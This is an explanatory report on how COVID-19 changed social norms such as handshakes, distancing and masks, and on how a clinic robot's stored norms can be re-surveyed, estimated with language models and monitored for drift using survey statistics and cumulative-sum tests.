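The change in distancing norms might have been part of a general tightening, in which people under threat become stricter about everything. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) expected such a tightening in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They surveyed people in 43 countries between April and December 2019 and again in the same countries between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in all.

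The one clear change was in norms on handwashing. Respondents were given six situations and asked in which of them people should wash their hands. They ticked 4.07 on average before the pandemic and 4.50 after it began, and the average rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data. Disapproval of unrelated offences, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, hardly changed, and neither did views on how people who break norms should be treated. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, respondents' sense that their country has many strong norms weakened slightly, and they reported punishing offenders slightly less often. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, which covers the same countries and months, reports that broad values such as individualism also stayed stable.

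Based on this finding, someone who maintains a norm set can start by checking the entries that people connect with the threat after a shock, and the rest can probably wait for the regular survey. However, the finding covers only the first few months, and the respondents were mostly young city dwellers who were easy to reach. The survey also had no questions about masks or standing distance, because nobody in 2019 had a reason to include them.

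According to *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden*, only two of the survey's 13 hygiene items changed significantly between 2019 and 2020: washing one's hands after coming home and washing them after shaking hands. The norm of washing after a handshake became stronger, but the item did not cover whether people should still shake hands.

Evidence on handshaking is very thin. *The post-pandemic era*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, asked people whether they would feel normal and safe shaking hands with family, friends and colleagues once the pandemic was over. Among Saudi citizens, 39% agreed, 26% disagreed and the rest were neutral, while among foreign residents 25% agreed and 45% disagreed. These are predictions about people the respondents already knew, and the German predictions about distance are a reason not to rely on them. No known study measures handshaking before and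 after the pandemic, and none from 2024 or later shows where the custom has settled.

### Laws that outlast norms, and norms that outlast laws

A new law can change a norm quickly. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2021), in *How laws affect the perception of norms*, used daily survey data from around the start of the UK lockdown. The law drastically changed what people believed others did and expected about distancing. It did this mostly by giving people information that moved their beliefs towards the actual norm. In Bicchieri's terms, the announcement corrected mistaken expectations.

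The law is a much poorer guide to how long a norm lasts. Throughout the pandemic, Italy's official rule was to stay at least one metre apart in public, but the government could not enforce it in everyday encounters. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* (Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2024) tracked the distancing norm in Rome from June 2021 to February 2022, using ten separate samples totalling 1,977 people. Participants moved a slider on a picture of a supermarket queue to show how far apart they thought other Romans stood, and how far apart they thought other Romans believed people should stand. They also set the distance at which they thought others would tell someone to step back, and the distance at which they thought others would approve of doing so. The best estimate won a small prize, to encourage accurate answers.

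As deaths from COVID-19 fell in the summer of 2021, these expectations weakened, although the one-metre rule had not changed. When deaths rose again in the autumn, the expectations recovered, but late and only partly. A robot that kept the distance set by the regulation would have been stricter than the community in August, and then for a while would have been following a rule that few people were ready to defend.

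Vriens and colleagues also asked participants in the last two samples whether knowing more about the distancing norm would affect their willingness to speak up when someone stood too close. They were more willing to intervene if most Romans would do so, and less willing if most Romans kept their distance. People seem to leave correction to others when a norm looks strong. If nobody in a waiting room corrects anyone, that can therefore mean either that the norm is secure or that it has lapsed.

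People in Japan kept wearing masks after the official requirement had gone. *Habitual Mask Wearing as Part of COVID-19 Control in Japan* reports that 83.7% of 2,640 people surveyed in February 2023 usually wore a mask, more than in the early stages of the pandemic, and that they did so mainly because of social norms. That May, the government reclassified COVID-19 and relaxed its rules. Five to six weeks later, Hirano, Iwashita and colleagues (2025) surveyed 471 students at one university for *Factors associated with the mask-wearing behavior of university students in Japan*. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the students averaged 3.74 for wearing a mask when going out, but most wore masks either a great deal or hardly at all.

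The two Japanese surveys cannot show how far mask wearing fell, because one covered the general population and the other covered students. The student survey does suggest why it continued. The best predictor of wearing a mask was unease without one, with a standardised weight of 0.59, against 0.16 for fear of infection. Worry about seeming aloof without a mask was also less closely linked to mask wearing. Wearing a mask therefore seems to have been more a comfortable habit than something people demanded of each other. In the robot's terms, prevalence remained considerable in part of the community, while deontic force may have been close to zero. Japan is also a special case, since 44% of the students were used to wearing masks before the pandemic because of hay fever and similar complaints.

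The American study *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* shows how to collect the data needed to tell such cases apart. Researchers asked people about their own mask wearing at 18 points in time, and at 11 of these they also asked separately what others did and what others approved of. They concluded that seeing others wear masks led people to wear them. If that holds generally, a count of masks at the clinic's entrance would show a change before an opinion survey did. As with distance and handshakes, measurements from 2024 to 2026 are missing, so the current mask norm is unknown.

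### The robots that enforced distance and masks

While these norms were changing, hospitals and shops were using robots to enforce them. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2020), in *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being*, collected 240 cases from 41 countries of social robots being deployed or adapted because of the pandemic. Of these, 122 were in hospitals. In 63 cases the robot worked as a receptionist, and in 67 it enforced protective measures by checking for masks, distance or fever, and could ask a person to put on a mask or refuse them entry. The cases come from news reports, manufacturers' websites and similar sources, so the proportions may reflect which uses made good publicity, but reception robots that enforced mask rules were an ordinary product in 2020.

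Other operators converted machines they already had. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) describes driving, walking and flying robots that announced distancing rules over loudspeakers or directed police to places where people were breaking them.

Reports on how people reacted are rarer. In *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020), engineers sent a four-legged robot into city streets to ask groups of pedestrians to keep apart. About half of those it asked did so, and most of the others glanced at it and walked on. The city had no COVID-19 patients at the time, and the engineers suspect that this reduced compliance. If so, the robot was enforcing a norm that local people then saw little need for.

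*COVID-Robot* (2020) presents a robot that approached people standing too close together and displayed a warning on a screen. Its developers could test it only in their laboratory, and they admit that it could not distinguish strangers from members of one household. The norm was for strangers to keep apart, so a robot that applies it to a mother and child misjudges the context, even if its distance value is up to date.

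Work on such machines continued for some time. *Covy* (2022), which describes a cheaper robot for detecting breaches of distancing, appeared that July, nearly a year after the Roman norm had begun to weaken. There is little record of what happened to the robots already in use. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer stopped collecting cases in November 2020, too early to show when operators switched the reminders off, or whether some forgot to.

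No known study has measured how far people like to stay from a robot both before and after the pandemic, and comparing separate older and newer experiments would be risky. *SensHRPS* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that preferred distance varies with a robot's size, direction of movement, facial expression and role, that people often want more space from taller or more human-like robots, and that researchers have measured preferred distance in many different ways. The clinic can't assume that the figures for distance between people apply to its robot, so it would have to repeat its own test with that robot.

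### The clinic robot from 2019 to 2026

The clinic's four unchanged entries and the following assessments of them are invented, but the assessments are based on the studies wherever the studies have relevant findings.

| Entry from 2019 | April 2020 | 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a handshake (+0.4) | Wrong: visitors object to the offer | Probably wrong: visitors are divided | Unknown |
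| Keep about one metre away (+0.6) | Wrong: visitors want nearly two metres | Wrong when infections are high, doubtful otherwise | Probably right |
| Offer a mask to a visitor with a cough (+0.2) | Wrong: too weak, and soon too narrow | Wrong: too weak | Unknown, perhaps still too weak |
| No phone calls in the waiting room (−0.5) | Right | Right | Probably right, apart from slow drift |

In April 2020 the robot holds out its hand to every visitor. This is its most serious error, because people now forbid handshakes and the sign of the norm's force has changed. The mask entry is now wrong in two ways. People demand masks much more strongly than before, and they soon expect them of everyone who comes in, so the context "visitor with a cough" is too narrow. The phone entry is still correct, as the 43-country survey would suggest, but the robot carries it out badly by coming within a metre of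 callers to ask them to step outside.

The clinic never changed the distance entry, but by 2026 it is probably right again. An inspection today would find the robot standing where people want it to, and no record that it stood too close for two or three years.

Suppose instead that the staff had promptly rewritten three entries in April 2020 to rule out handshakes, set the distance at two metres and require masks for everyone. The robot would have behaved well that spring. If they had then left the new entries alone, by 2023 it would have made the opposite mistake, talking to patients from twice the distance they found natural and asking healthy people to cover their faces. Standing too far away is a milder mistake than standing too close. Welsch and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 10 cm too much caused less discomfort than 10 cm too little. This supports choosing the larger distance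 while the norm is uncertain, but not keeping it for six years.

An expiry date and a named trigger would both have helped, but at different stages of the pandemic. If the 2019 entries had carried a two-year expiry date, the staff would have reviewed them in spring 2021, a year too late for the first changes. A trigger such as "the health authority issues advice on contact, distance or masks" would have prompted a review in March 2020. The staff would have had no time for a proper survey then, but the British findings suggest that in its first weeks, a new and well-publicised rule is a reasonable stand-in for the norm.

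For the emergency entries of April 2020, the expiry date matters because no single event marked the end of the pandemic norms. But a four-month limit would have run out in August 2020, when the Germans' preferred distance was at its summer low. A new value chosen then would have been wrong again by October, so the clinic's staff would have had to give the replacement an early expiry date too.

The end of a legal rule is an unreliable signal for removing an emergency entry. In Rome the distance norm weakened while the rule was still in force, and in Japan many people kept wearing masks after the rules had relaxed. Infection figures would have been a better signal for distance, though expectations in Rome lagged behind them. Staff can use a change in the law or in infection figures as a prompt to ask people again, but they can't work out the new value from either. A robot that automatically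 returned to its 2019 entries on the day the law changed would have started shaking hands, even though the legal decision was about something else.

The law is better kept out of the norm set. If a government makes masks compulsory in clinics, the robot has to ask visitors to wear them whatever the visitors think, and the staff can store that as a separate instruction that ends when the law does. If the staff had entered it as a norm with a force of +1, they would have had no record in 2023 of whether visitors wanted each other to wear masks once the law no longer required it.

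The handshake remains the hardest entry to restore, though the norm may only be dormant, in Bicchieri's sense. A sensible setting for October 2026 would be for the robot to shake hands when a visitor offers but not offer first, until the clinic has asked its patients about handshakes.

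## Deciding when to survey the community again

The clinic's staff last surveyed patients in the spring of 2019, so they do not know whether the robot should offer handshakes again. They have to repeat the survey (re-elicitation) and decide how often to do so. Monthly surveys would keep the norm set current until patients got tired of answering. Longer gaps between surveys take less work but give the stored norms more time to become outdated. The longest safe gap depends on how fast norms drift and how many people answered the previous survey.

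### How long a survey stays accurate enough

A surveyed endorsement rate is slightly wrong from the first day, because chance decides which members of the community happen to answer. Statisticians describe this error with a margin, m. In 95 out of 100 random samples, the result lies within m of the true rate. For a true rate p and n respondents,

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Near 50% endorsement, the margin is about 5 percentage points with 400 respondents and about 10 with 100.

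After the survey, the true rate drifts by d points a year while the stored rate stays where it was. In the worst case, the sampling error and the drift go the same way, and after T years the stored rate is wrong by m + dT. If the maintainer tolerates an error of at most t points, then

m + dT ≤ t, so T ≤ (t − m) / d

Suppose the clinic tolerates an error of 10 points and the norm drifts by 2 points a year. With 400 respondents, the survey's margin of error is 5 points, so the clinic can wait (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5 years before surveying again. With 100 respondents, the margin is already 10 points, so no wait is defensible.

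| Respondents | Margin near 50% (points) | Longest wait | Respondents needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | Practically none | – |
| 200 | 6.9 | 1.5 years | 130 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 2.5 years | 160 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.4 years | 290 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 3.8 years | 420 |

Increasing the sample size soon stops being worth the money. Going from 400 to 1,600 respondents delays the next survey by only about 15 months, and even surveying the entire community would delay it by only five years in total. The plan that needs the fewest respondents per year lets the margin of error take up two thirds of the tolerance, which here means surveying about 216 people every 20 months. If each round also has a large fixed cost, such as preparing the questionnaire and briefing staff, fewer and larger surveys are better.

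The drift of 2 points a year is only an illustration. The measured changes in everyday norms are changes in average ratings, and converting them into percentage points of endorsement depends on how many people were close to changing from "no" to "yes". For example, if answers on a six-point scale form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, a rise of 0.2 in the average moves about 6% of people across the midpoint when the curve is centred there, but only about 1% when its centre is two standard deviations away. On the same assumption, even the largest average change over twenty years, for crying, comes to less than one point a year. So 2 points is probably high for a quiet year, although a clinic whose patients turn over quickly could exceed it.

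The tolerance should depend on what the robot does with the entry. Suppose the clinic drops a norm once fewer than half of its patients endorse it. The mask entry, at 55%, is then only 5 points above the cutoff, which leaves no room for drift even with 400 respondents. The distance entry, at 90%, is 40 points above it, so the formula allows a wait of more than 18 years. That figure should not be taken literally, because the formula covers only steady drift, and the pandemic overturned the distance entry within a year.

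The margin is smaller when most people agree (about 6 points for 100 respondents at 90% endorsement) and when the community itself is small. If a robot serves an office of 150 people and 100 of them answer, the margin near 50% is under 6 points, because only 50 people's opinions remain unknown. However, the margin covers only the error due to chance. If the patients who fill in the form are mostly retired people with time to spare, increasing the number of responses from a hundred to a thousand will not make the sample more representative.

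### What a second survey can detect

Estimating a rate is easier than showing that it has changed, because both surveys contribute sampling error. If two separate samples of n people answer the same question, the smallest shift that they reliably reveal is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

"Reliably" here means that a real shift of this size gives a statistically significant result 80% of the time (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. When endorsement is near 50%, the smallest shift the clinic can reliably detect is about 20 points with 100 people in each wave, 10 points with 400, and 5 points with 1,600.

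At 2 points a year, the true rate will have moved by 5 points when the clinic surveys again after 2.5 years, but two waves of 400 people have only about a 29% chance of showing a shift of that size as significant. The result will therefore probably be "no significant change", even though the norm has drifted as expected. The staff should still replace the old entry with the new figure, which is the better estimate of the current rate, and keep the old figure on record to build up a trend over three or four waves.

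A first survey that was large enough to discover norms may be too small to serve as a baseline for measuring change. When Malle and colleagues asked 80 people to list norms for pictured scenes, only about 20 of them, if the groups were equal, listed prescriptions for any one scene. That was enough to find each scene's leading norms, as the study intended. But if someone repeated the task with the same number of people, a norm that half of the first group had listed would have to gain or lose about 44 percentage points for the change to show up reliably.

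Rating scales have the same problem. The American ratings of January 2023 cover 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Each participant rated 50 of them, and each combination received about 40 ratings, with a typical standard error of 0.32 on the ten-point scale (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*). A repeat survey of the same size would reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 points or more in a single combination. Averaging a behaviour's ratings over many situations makes smaller shifts detectable, but a robot's entries are for particular situations.

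### False alarms when many norms are tested together

Suppose the clinic's norm set has grown to 40 entries and none of the norms has changed. If the staff test each entry at the 5% level, they should expect two false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. But the tests are not independent, because the same people answer all the questions. A sample that happens to contain many strict people can make a dozen norms look stricter at once, and the staff could easily mistake this for the whole community becoming stricter.

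The simplest but strict remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 entries and 400 people per wave, this raises the smallest reliably detectable shift from about 10 points to about 14. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It uses each entry's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The maintainer ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 10% × rank / 40, and flags that entry and all those ranked before it. On average, at most a tenth of the flagged entries will be false alarms.

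A clinic can also put the flagged questions to a new group of 400 people and keep only the changes that appear again in the same direction. This reduces the expected number of false alarms from two to less than 0.1, but it also misses more real changes. A real shift of 10 points has an 80% chance of passing one round and only a 64% chance of passing both. For an entry where an outdated value would seriously offend people, that is too many misses, and the staff should accept some false alarms instead.

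### Four schedules compared

The costs below assume a budget of about 160 respondents a year, enough to survey 400 people every 2.5 years. These costs are illustrative, and a clinic would have to add its own staff time.

| Schedule | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 400 people every 2.5 years | A sudden change goes unnoticed until the next survey |
| Event-triggered | Nothing in a quiet year, 400 people after each event | Slow drift never sets off a survey |
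| Rolling | 13 people every month | The running average blurs a sudden change |
| Indicator items | Five questions to 80 people every six months, plus 400 people when an answer shifts | Norms that resemble none of the five questions change unseen |

Surveying at fixed intervals works well when norms drift slowly, and it is easy to check whether the schedule was kept. Event-triggered surveys suit shocks, but someone has to list the events in advance, and the list will reflect shocks that people remember. A survey in the middle of a crisis also records a temporary state, so each event calls for at least two surveys, one soon after it begins and another once things have calmed down.

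A rolling survey collects answers continuously, but 13 people a month give a margin of about 27 points, so a single month's result is almost worthless. Pooling twelve months reduces the margin to about 8 points but makes changes slower to appear. If endorsement of handshakes drops by 40 points in March, only a quarter of the pooled answers at the end of May come from after the drop, and the running average has fallen by just 10 points. Staff who plot shorter periods separately would see the change earlier, but with more noise.

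False alarms add to the cost of using indicator items. Five questions, each tested at the 5% level, produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of rounds. With two rounds a year, the clinic would run an unnecessary full survey roughly every two years, about as often as it would run one under the fixed interval. Testing at the 1% level reduces this to about once in ten years, but comparing 80 new answers with the 400 from the last full survey would then detect only shifts of about 21 points or more. The items can therefore flag large changes but cannot track drift. The results also depend on which questions the clinic chooses. In the first months of the pandemic, answers about handwashing would have shifted, while answers about headphones at a funeral would have stayed almost the same.

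Large public surveys mostly follow a schedule. The General Social Survey ran in most years from 1972 to 1994 and has run roughly every two years since. The European Commission's Eurobarometer, which interviews about 1,000 people in most member states, asked Europeans about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Samples of that size can reveal shifts of about 6 percentage points within a country, but the questions were more about attitudes to robots than norms for their behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, repeats its Global Dialogues on artificial intelligence several times a year. Each round covers many countries, which suits a worldwide picture but leaves too few respondents in most countries to measure a national trend. None of these surveys covers the visitors to a particular clinic.

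The best use of the clinic's money is to survey at a fixed interval and also after any event on a list of triggers. The regular surveys catch drift that isn't tied to a listed event, and the extra surveys catch changes that could otherwise go undetected for up to 2.5 years. Monthly surveys make sense for an operator with many robots and a steady flow of users, where 100 answers a month cost little. The clinic is overdue under both the interval and the event list, since its last survey was seven years ago and there has been a pandemic since then.

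### The same people or new ones

Surveying the same people twice can detect smaller changes than surveying two separate samples. People who liked handshakes in the first wave mostly still like them in the second, so stable differences between people cancel out when the staff compare each person's two answers. If individual answers correlate at 0.5 between waves, a panel of 400 can reliably detect a shift of about 7 points, compared with 10 for separate samples of 400. At that correlation, a panel of 200 is as sensitive as 400 new respondents in each wave.

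But panels shrink over time. The German study of standing distance lost more than half of its 136 participants within five months, and the people who stay are often the more interested ones. Repeated questions may also make people think about a norm they would otherwise follow automatically. Most importantly for a robot, a panel leaves out newcomers. If a clinic's norms change because a student residence has opened nearby, a panel recruited in 2019 will not detect the change.

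Fresh samples include newcomers, but they make it hard to tell real change from changes in who answers. A compromise is to keep about half the respondents from each wave and replace the rest. The returning respondents show whether people have changed their minds, and the new ones show whether the community's membership has changed. Comparing the new respondents with the original sample by age and length of membership helps to separate these two kinds of change. If privacy concerns prevent a clinic from tracking individuals, it should use fresh samples, recruited the same way each time.

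### Keeping the questions comparable

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* is a useful model for a repeat survey. The researchers took their situations, most of their behaviours and their six-point scale from the survey of the early 2000s, and added three behaviours, including the use of a mobile phone. In the older survey, all participants rated every combination of situation and behaviour. In the new one, each person rated a random selection, which shortened the questionnaire but left an average of only about 54 ratings per combination in each society. A clinic with 40 entries faces the same choice. To get 400 answers to each question, it needs 400 patients if everyone answers all 40, but 1,600 if each patient answers only ten.

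Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answers more than years of drift in the community's norms. In the General Social Survey, far more Americans want higher spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". If the clinic's old question used the phrase "keeping a polite distance" and the new one uses "keeping one metre away", any difference between the answers could come from the wording.

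Keeping the wording identical doesn't fully protect the comparison either, because what a phrase describes can change. "Listening to music on headphones" described a rarer activity in 2001 than it does today, when people wear small earphones all day. Where the old wording no longer fits, the clinic can give it to a random half of the respondents and give the new wording to the other half in the same wave. The difference between the halves shows how much of an apparent change comes from the wording. With 200 people in each half, that difference has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the clinic can detect only a large wording effect.

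New questions have no earlier answers to compare with, which is a reason to add them early. For the clinic, the obvious additions are questions about elbow bumps and masks for all visitors, and an open question about behaviour the survey doesn't list.

### What to ask about each norm

The wording also has to separate what people think from what they believe others think. Strimling and his colleagues argue that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they mainly report their impression of a shared standard, and only partly their own preference. If so, an appropriateness rating can stay the same long after most people have privately turned against a norm. For each important entry, the clinic could ask three things:

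- Are you supposed to shake hands at reception here?
- Do you personally think that people ought to?
- Out of 100 patients, how many do you think would say yes to the previous question?

Suppose 80% of patients say handshakes are expected and only 35% think people ought to offer them, but they guess, on average, that 70 in 100 think so. This is pluralistic ignorance. Such a norm can collapse suddenly, so the entry needs an earlier survey than the 80% alone would justify. If the average guess falls to 50 in the next wave while private opinion stays at 35%, people are finding out what others think. A survey that asked only whether handshakes are expected might show no change. A small prize for the most accurate guess, as in the Roman study, should discourage careless answers.

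The question should also name who is acting. In the economic experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate it was to give another person various shares of a sum of money. Overall, they rated the same divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a human did, and the gap was larger for stingy divisions than for generous ones. Dividing money is very different from greeting visitors, but the result gives reason not to assume that a norm between people applies unchanged to a machine. The clinic's 2019 questions were about people. Its next survey should repeat them so that answers can be compared over time, and add a version about the robot, such as "Should the robot offer to shake hands?"

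### Can a language model replace the survey?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on large amounts of text and can estimate in seconds how people would rate a behaviour. They do this well for one country at one time. Strimling and his colleagues used four models to predict the average American rating for each of the 555 combinations from 2023. The predictions explained between 82% and 91% of the variation. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants, and those from each of the other three models were closer than the ratings of at least 96% of participants.

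That comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models predicted an average. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* makes a fairer comparison by having 320 people also estimate what Americans think. The models still did clearly better than the average person, and combinations of human and model estimates did even better.

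A survey, however, averages many people's answers. GPT-4.5's average error was 0.68 points on the ten-point scale, more than twice the typical standard error of an average from about 40 raters. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the average rating of six or seven randomly chosen Americans would have been as accurate as the best model's estimate. A clinic that can survey even 20 of its own patients, chosen without bias, has little to gain from a model's estimate of a norm it can ask them about.

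Asking several models does not help as much as asking several people, because the models' mistakes tend to coincide. The four models' errors correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the cinema as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and his colleagues suspect that "mumble" sounds negative in text, whereas people in a cinema may think of it as the considerate way to talk. Three of the four also rated reading in church as less appropriate than people did, perhaps because the participants thought of hymns and scripture. A robot needs this kind of knowledge about situations. *Where Norms and References Collide* tested whether models could use norms to work out which object a person means in physical tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving. Even the strongest models could not do this consistently.

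### Differences between places

The good results come from the United States as a whole. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with the recent survey of 90 societies. Within a society, the models ranked the 150 norms well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33.

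Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and his co-authors suggest that people write more openly about norms of vulgarity than about ordinary conduct. If they are right, models will be least accurate on the everyday behaviours that make up most of a robot's norm set, such as phone calls in a waiting room.

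Asking questions in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the respondents did. A robot that used norms from these models would tend to be too strict, and a designer who forgot to name the country would probably get roughly American norms.

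A clinic's norms can also differ from its country's. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that people's judgements varied within countries, so no single national answer represented them. A model's estimate for Sweden or Brazil is therefore weak evidence that one clinic's patients agree with it.

Most respondents in the survey of 90 societies were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates, so the student sample probably doesn't explain the poor results.

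### Whether models track change

To help decide when to survey again, a model would have to estimate accurately how norms have changed. Eriksson and his co-authors tested this with the 120 norms measured in 26 societies both in the early 2000s and in 2023–2024. They asked each model for the average rating today and twenty years ago, then compared the difference with the measured change.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with measured change | Direction right | Direction right, without headphones |
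|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 65% | 62% |
| Always answering "more permissive" | – | 56% | 51% |

Three of the four models were worse at predicting the direction of change than someone who always answers "more permissive". Most of what they got right came from the ten questions about headphones. Without those questions, the correlations for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were zero or slightly negative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retained a correlation of 0.35, but its estimated changes were then only about a twelfth as large as they should have been.

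Different people answered the two surveys, so the measured changes are uncertain and even a perfect model would not have scored 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Gemini's result suggests that some models can recover part of the past. But this test is easier than the maintainer's task, because the models had learned from text written throughout those twenty years. A maintainer needs to know what has changed since the last survey, and much of that may be more recent than anything in the model's training text.

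### The date of a model's norms

Every model has a training cut-off, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. A model with a cut-off in early 2020 would have learned almost nothing about pandemic greetings. But a recent cut-off doesn't guarantee recent norms, because most of the text is older and a model's answer mixes material from many years. Unlike a survey answer, a model's estimate therefore can't be dated, except that it is no later than the cut-off.

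Old training material can bring back norms that a community has dropped. Some researchers have proposed teaching artificial agents normal behaviour from text that illustrates it, such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain ideas about raising children that parents have since abandoned, and a robot trained on them would treat those ideas as current. Adding newer stories would help if someone kept doing it and removed the old ones. But even new stories may contain old norms, because children's writers often write about the world they grew up in.

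Switching to a newer model can make a stable norm appear to change. GPT-4.5 was available to Strimling's group in May 2025, but OpenAI had retired it by the end of that summer. For waving to a friend in one's own room, people gave an average rating of 7.7 out of 9, while GPT-4.5 had estimated 3.0 and GPT-5 estimated about 8.9. A maintainer who switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 between readings would have recorded a rise of almost six points in a norm that had not changed. Newer models are not always more accurate, either. GPT-5's average error was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for its predecessor. Anyone who stores a model's estimate should therefore record the exact version, cut-off date and prompt wording with it, and should never treat a difference between versions as drift.

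Mixing a model's estimate with survey answers, as the successful human–model combinations might suggest, is reasonable for a starting norm set when a clinic has few respondents, but in a repeat survey it hides part of any change. If the stored value is the average of the survey result and the model's estimate, and that estimate stays the same in both waves, a real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 5. The clinic can make better use of a model before the survey, for example to find behaviours missing from the questionnaire or spot ambiguous wording, and leave the ratings to its patients.

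## Noticing a change between surveys

In the two and a half years between surveys, the robot at the clinic's desk observes how people greet each other, queue and take phone calls. Its observations are too crude to replace a survey, but the staff can use them to decide whether to run the next one early.

### Four capacities and the data they need

The first edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* describes how people keep up with norms by watching others, asking when they join a new group, and responding when someone corrects them. It then lists four capacities that a robot or its designers need for the same purpose. It doesn't specify the data, but each capacity requires different records.

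| Capacity | What the robot has to record |
|---|---|
| Comparing people's behaviour with what the stored norms predict | Every occasion when the norm applied, with the date, the context and whether people followed it, plus the prevalence from the last survey |
| Asking people when it is too uncertain about a norm | A measure of uncertainty for each entry, a limit above which it asks, and the answers |
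| Taking instruction from people who bring it into a new context or notice its uncertainty | The instruction, the role of the person who gave it, and the context at that moment |
| Responding to feedback after it breaks a norm | Its own most recent actions, and people's reactions, from a frown to a written complaint |

To compare behaviour with a prediction, the robot has to count the people who follow the norm as well as those who break it. A log of incidents is not enough, because ten phone calls in a week amount to a higher rate of violation in a nearly empty waiting room than in a full one. The robot also needs a stored prevalence for the norm, which Malle's cube leaves out.

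The IEEE Global Initiative recommends asking once uncertainty passes a threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold. The clinic could have the robot ask whenever the cutoff for keeping an entry is within the survey's margin of error. With a cutoff of 50%, the robot would ask about the mask entry, which is at 55%, unless the clinic had surveyed more than about 380 people.

A robot gets instructions from whoever happens to be there, so a receptionist who tells it to stop offering masks may be reporting a norm or only her own preference. Feedback covers only what the robot does wrong, and it reveals norms that have tightened better than norms that have loosened. People frown at a robot that stands too close, but few visitors would have bothered to complain about one that still kept two metres away in 2023, because it would have seemed only a little distant.

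### A cumulative-sum test for one norm

The simplest way to compare behaviour with a prediction is to check the compliance rate each week, but a low rate can occur by chance. With 30 observations a week and a true rate of 90%, the weekly rate will often fall anywhere between 80% and 100%. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) instead adds up the evidence one observation at a time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and hospitals now use it to detect when complications become more frequent. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), surgery was the first major field to apply the version for yes-or-no outcomes.

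The test needs two rates, the normal one and the one the maintainer fears. Suppose that 90% of visitors normally keep one metre apart at the desk, and the clinic wants to know if this falls to 70%. Each observation then gets a weight, which is the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the feared rate than under the normal one:

violation: ln(0.30 / 0.10) = +1.10

compliance: ln(0.70 / 0.90) = −0.25

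The robot adds each weight w to a running sum S, which never falls below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

When the sum reaches a chosen threshold, the robot raises an alarm. If the first, third and fifth visitors stand too close and the second and fourth do not, the sum goes 1.10, 0.85, 1.95, 1.70, 2.80. Ten well-spaced visitors in a row would then bring it down to 0.30. Without the floor at zero, months of good behaviour would push the sum far below zero, and after a real change, violations would first have to bring it back up. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe this weakness in a simpler chart used by surgeons, where good runs can hide bad ones.

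While compliance stays at 90%, the sum loses 0.12 per observation on average, so it stays near zero. At 70%, it gains 0.154 per observation on average. As a rule of thumb, the detection delay is the threshold divided by this gain, so with a threshold of 4 the robot flags a real change after roughly 4 / 0.154 = 26 observations. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) uses the same approximation for large thresholds. At a threshold of 4, it slightly overestimates the delay because the floor stops the sum from falling below zero.

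If the threshold is too low, false alarms become too frequent. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the threshold. The actual average, calculated directly with the rounded weights, is much longer. All figures in the table are numbers of observations.

| Threshold | Delay, rule of thumb | Delay, calculated | Time to a false alarm, guaranteed minimum | Time to a false alarm, calculated |
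|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 230 |
| 4 | 26 | 23 | 55 | 690 |
| 5 | 33 | 29 | 148 | 1,900 |

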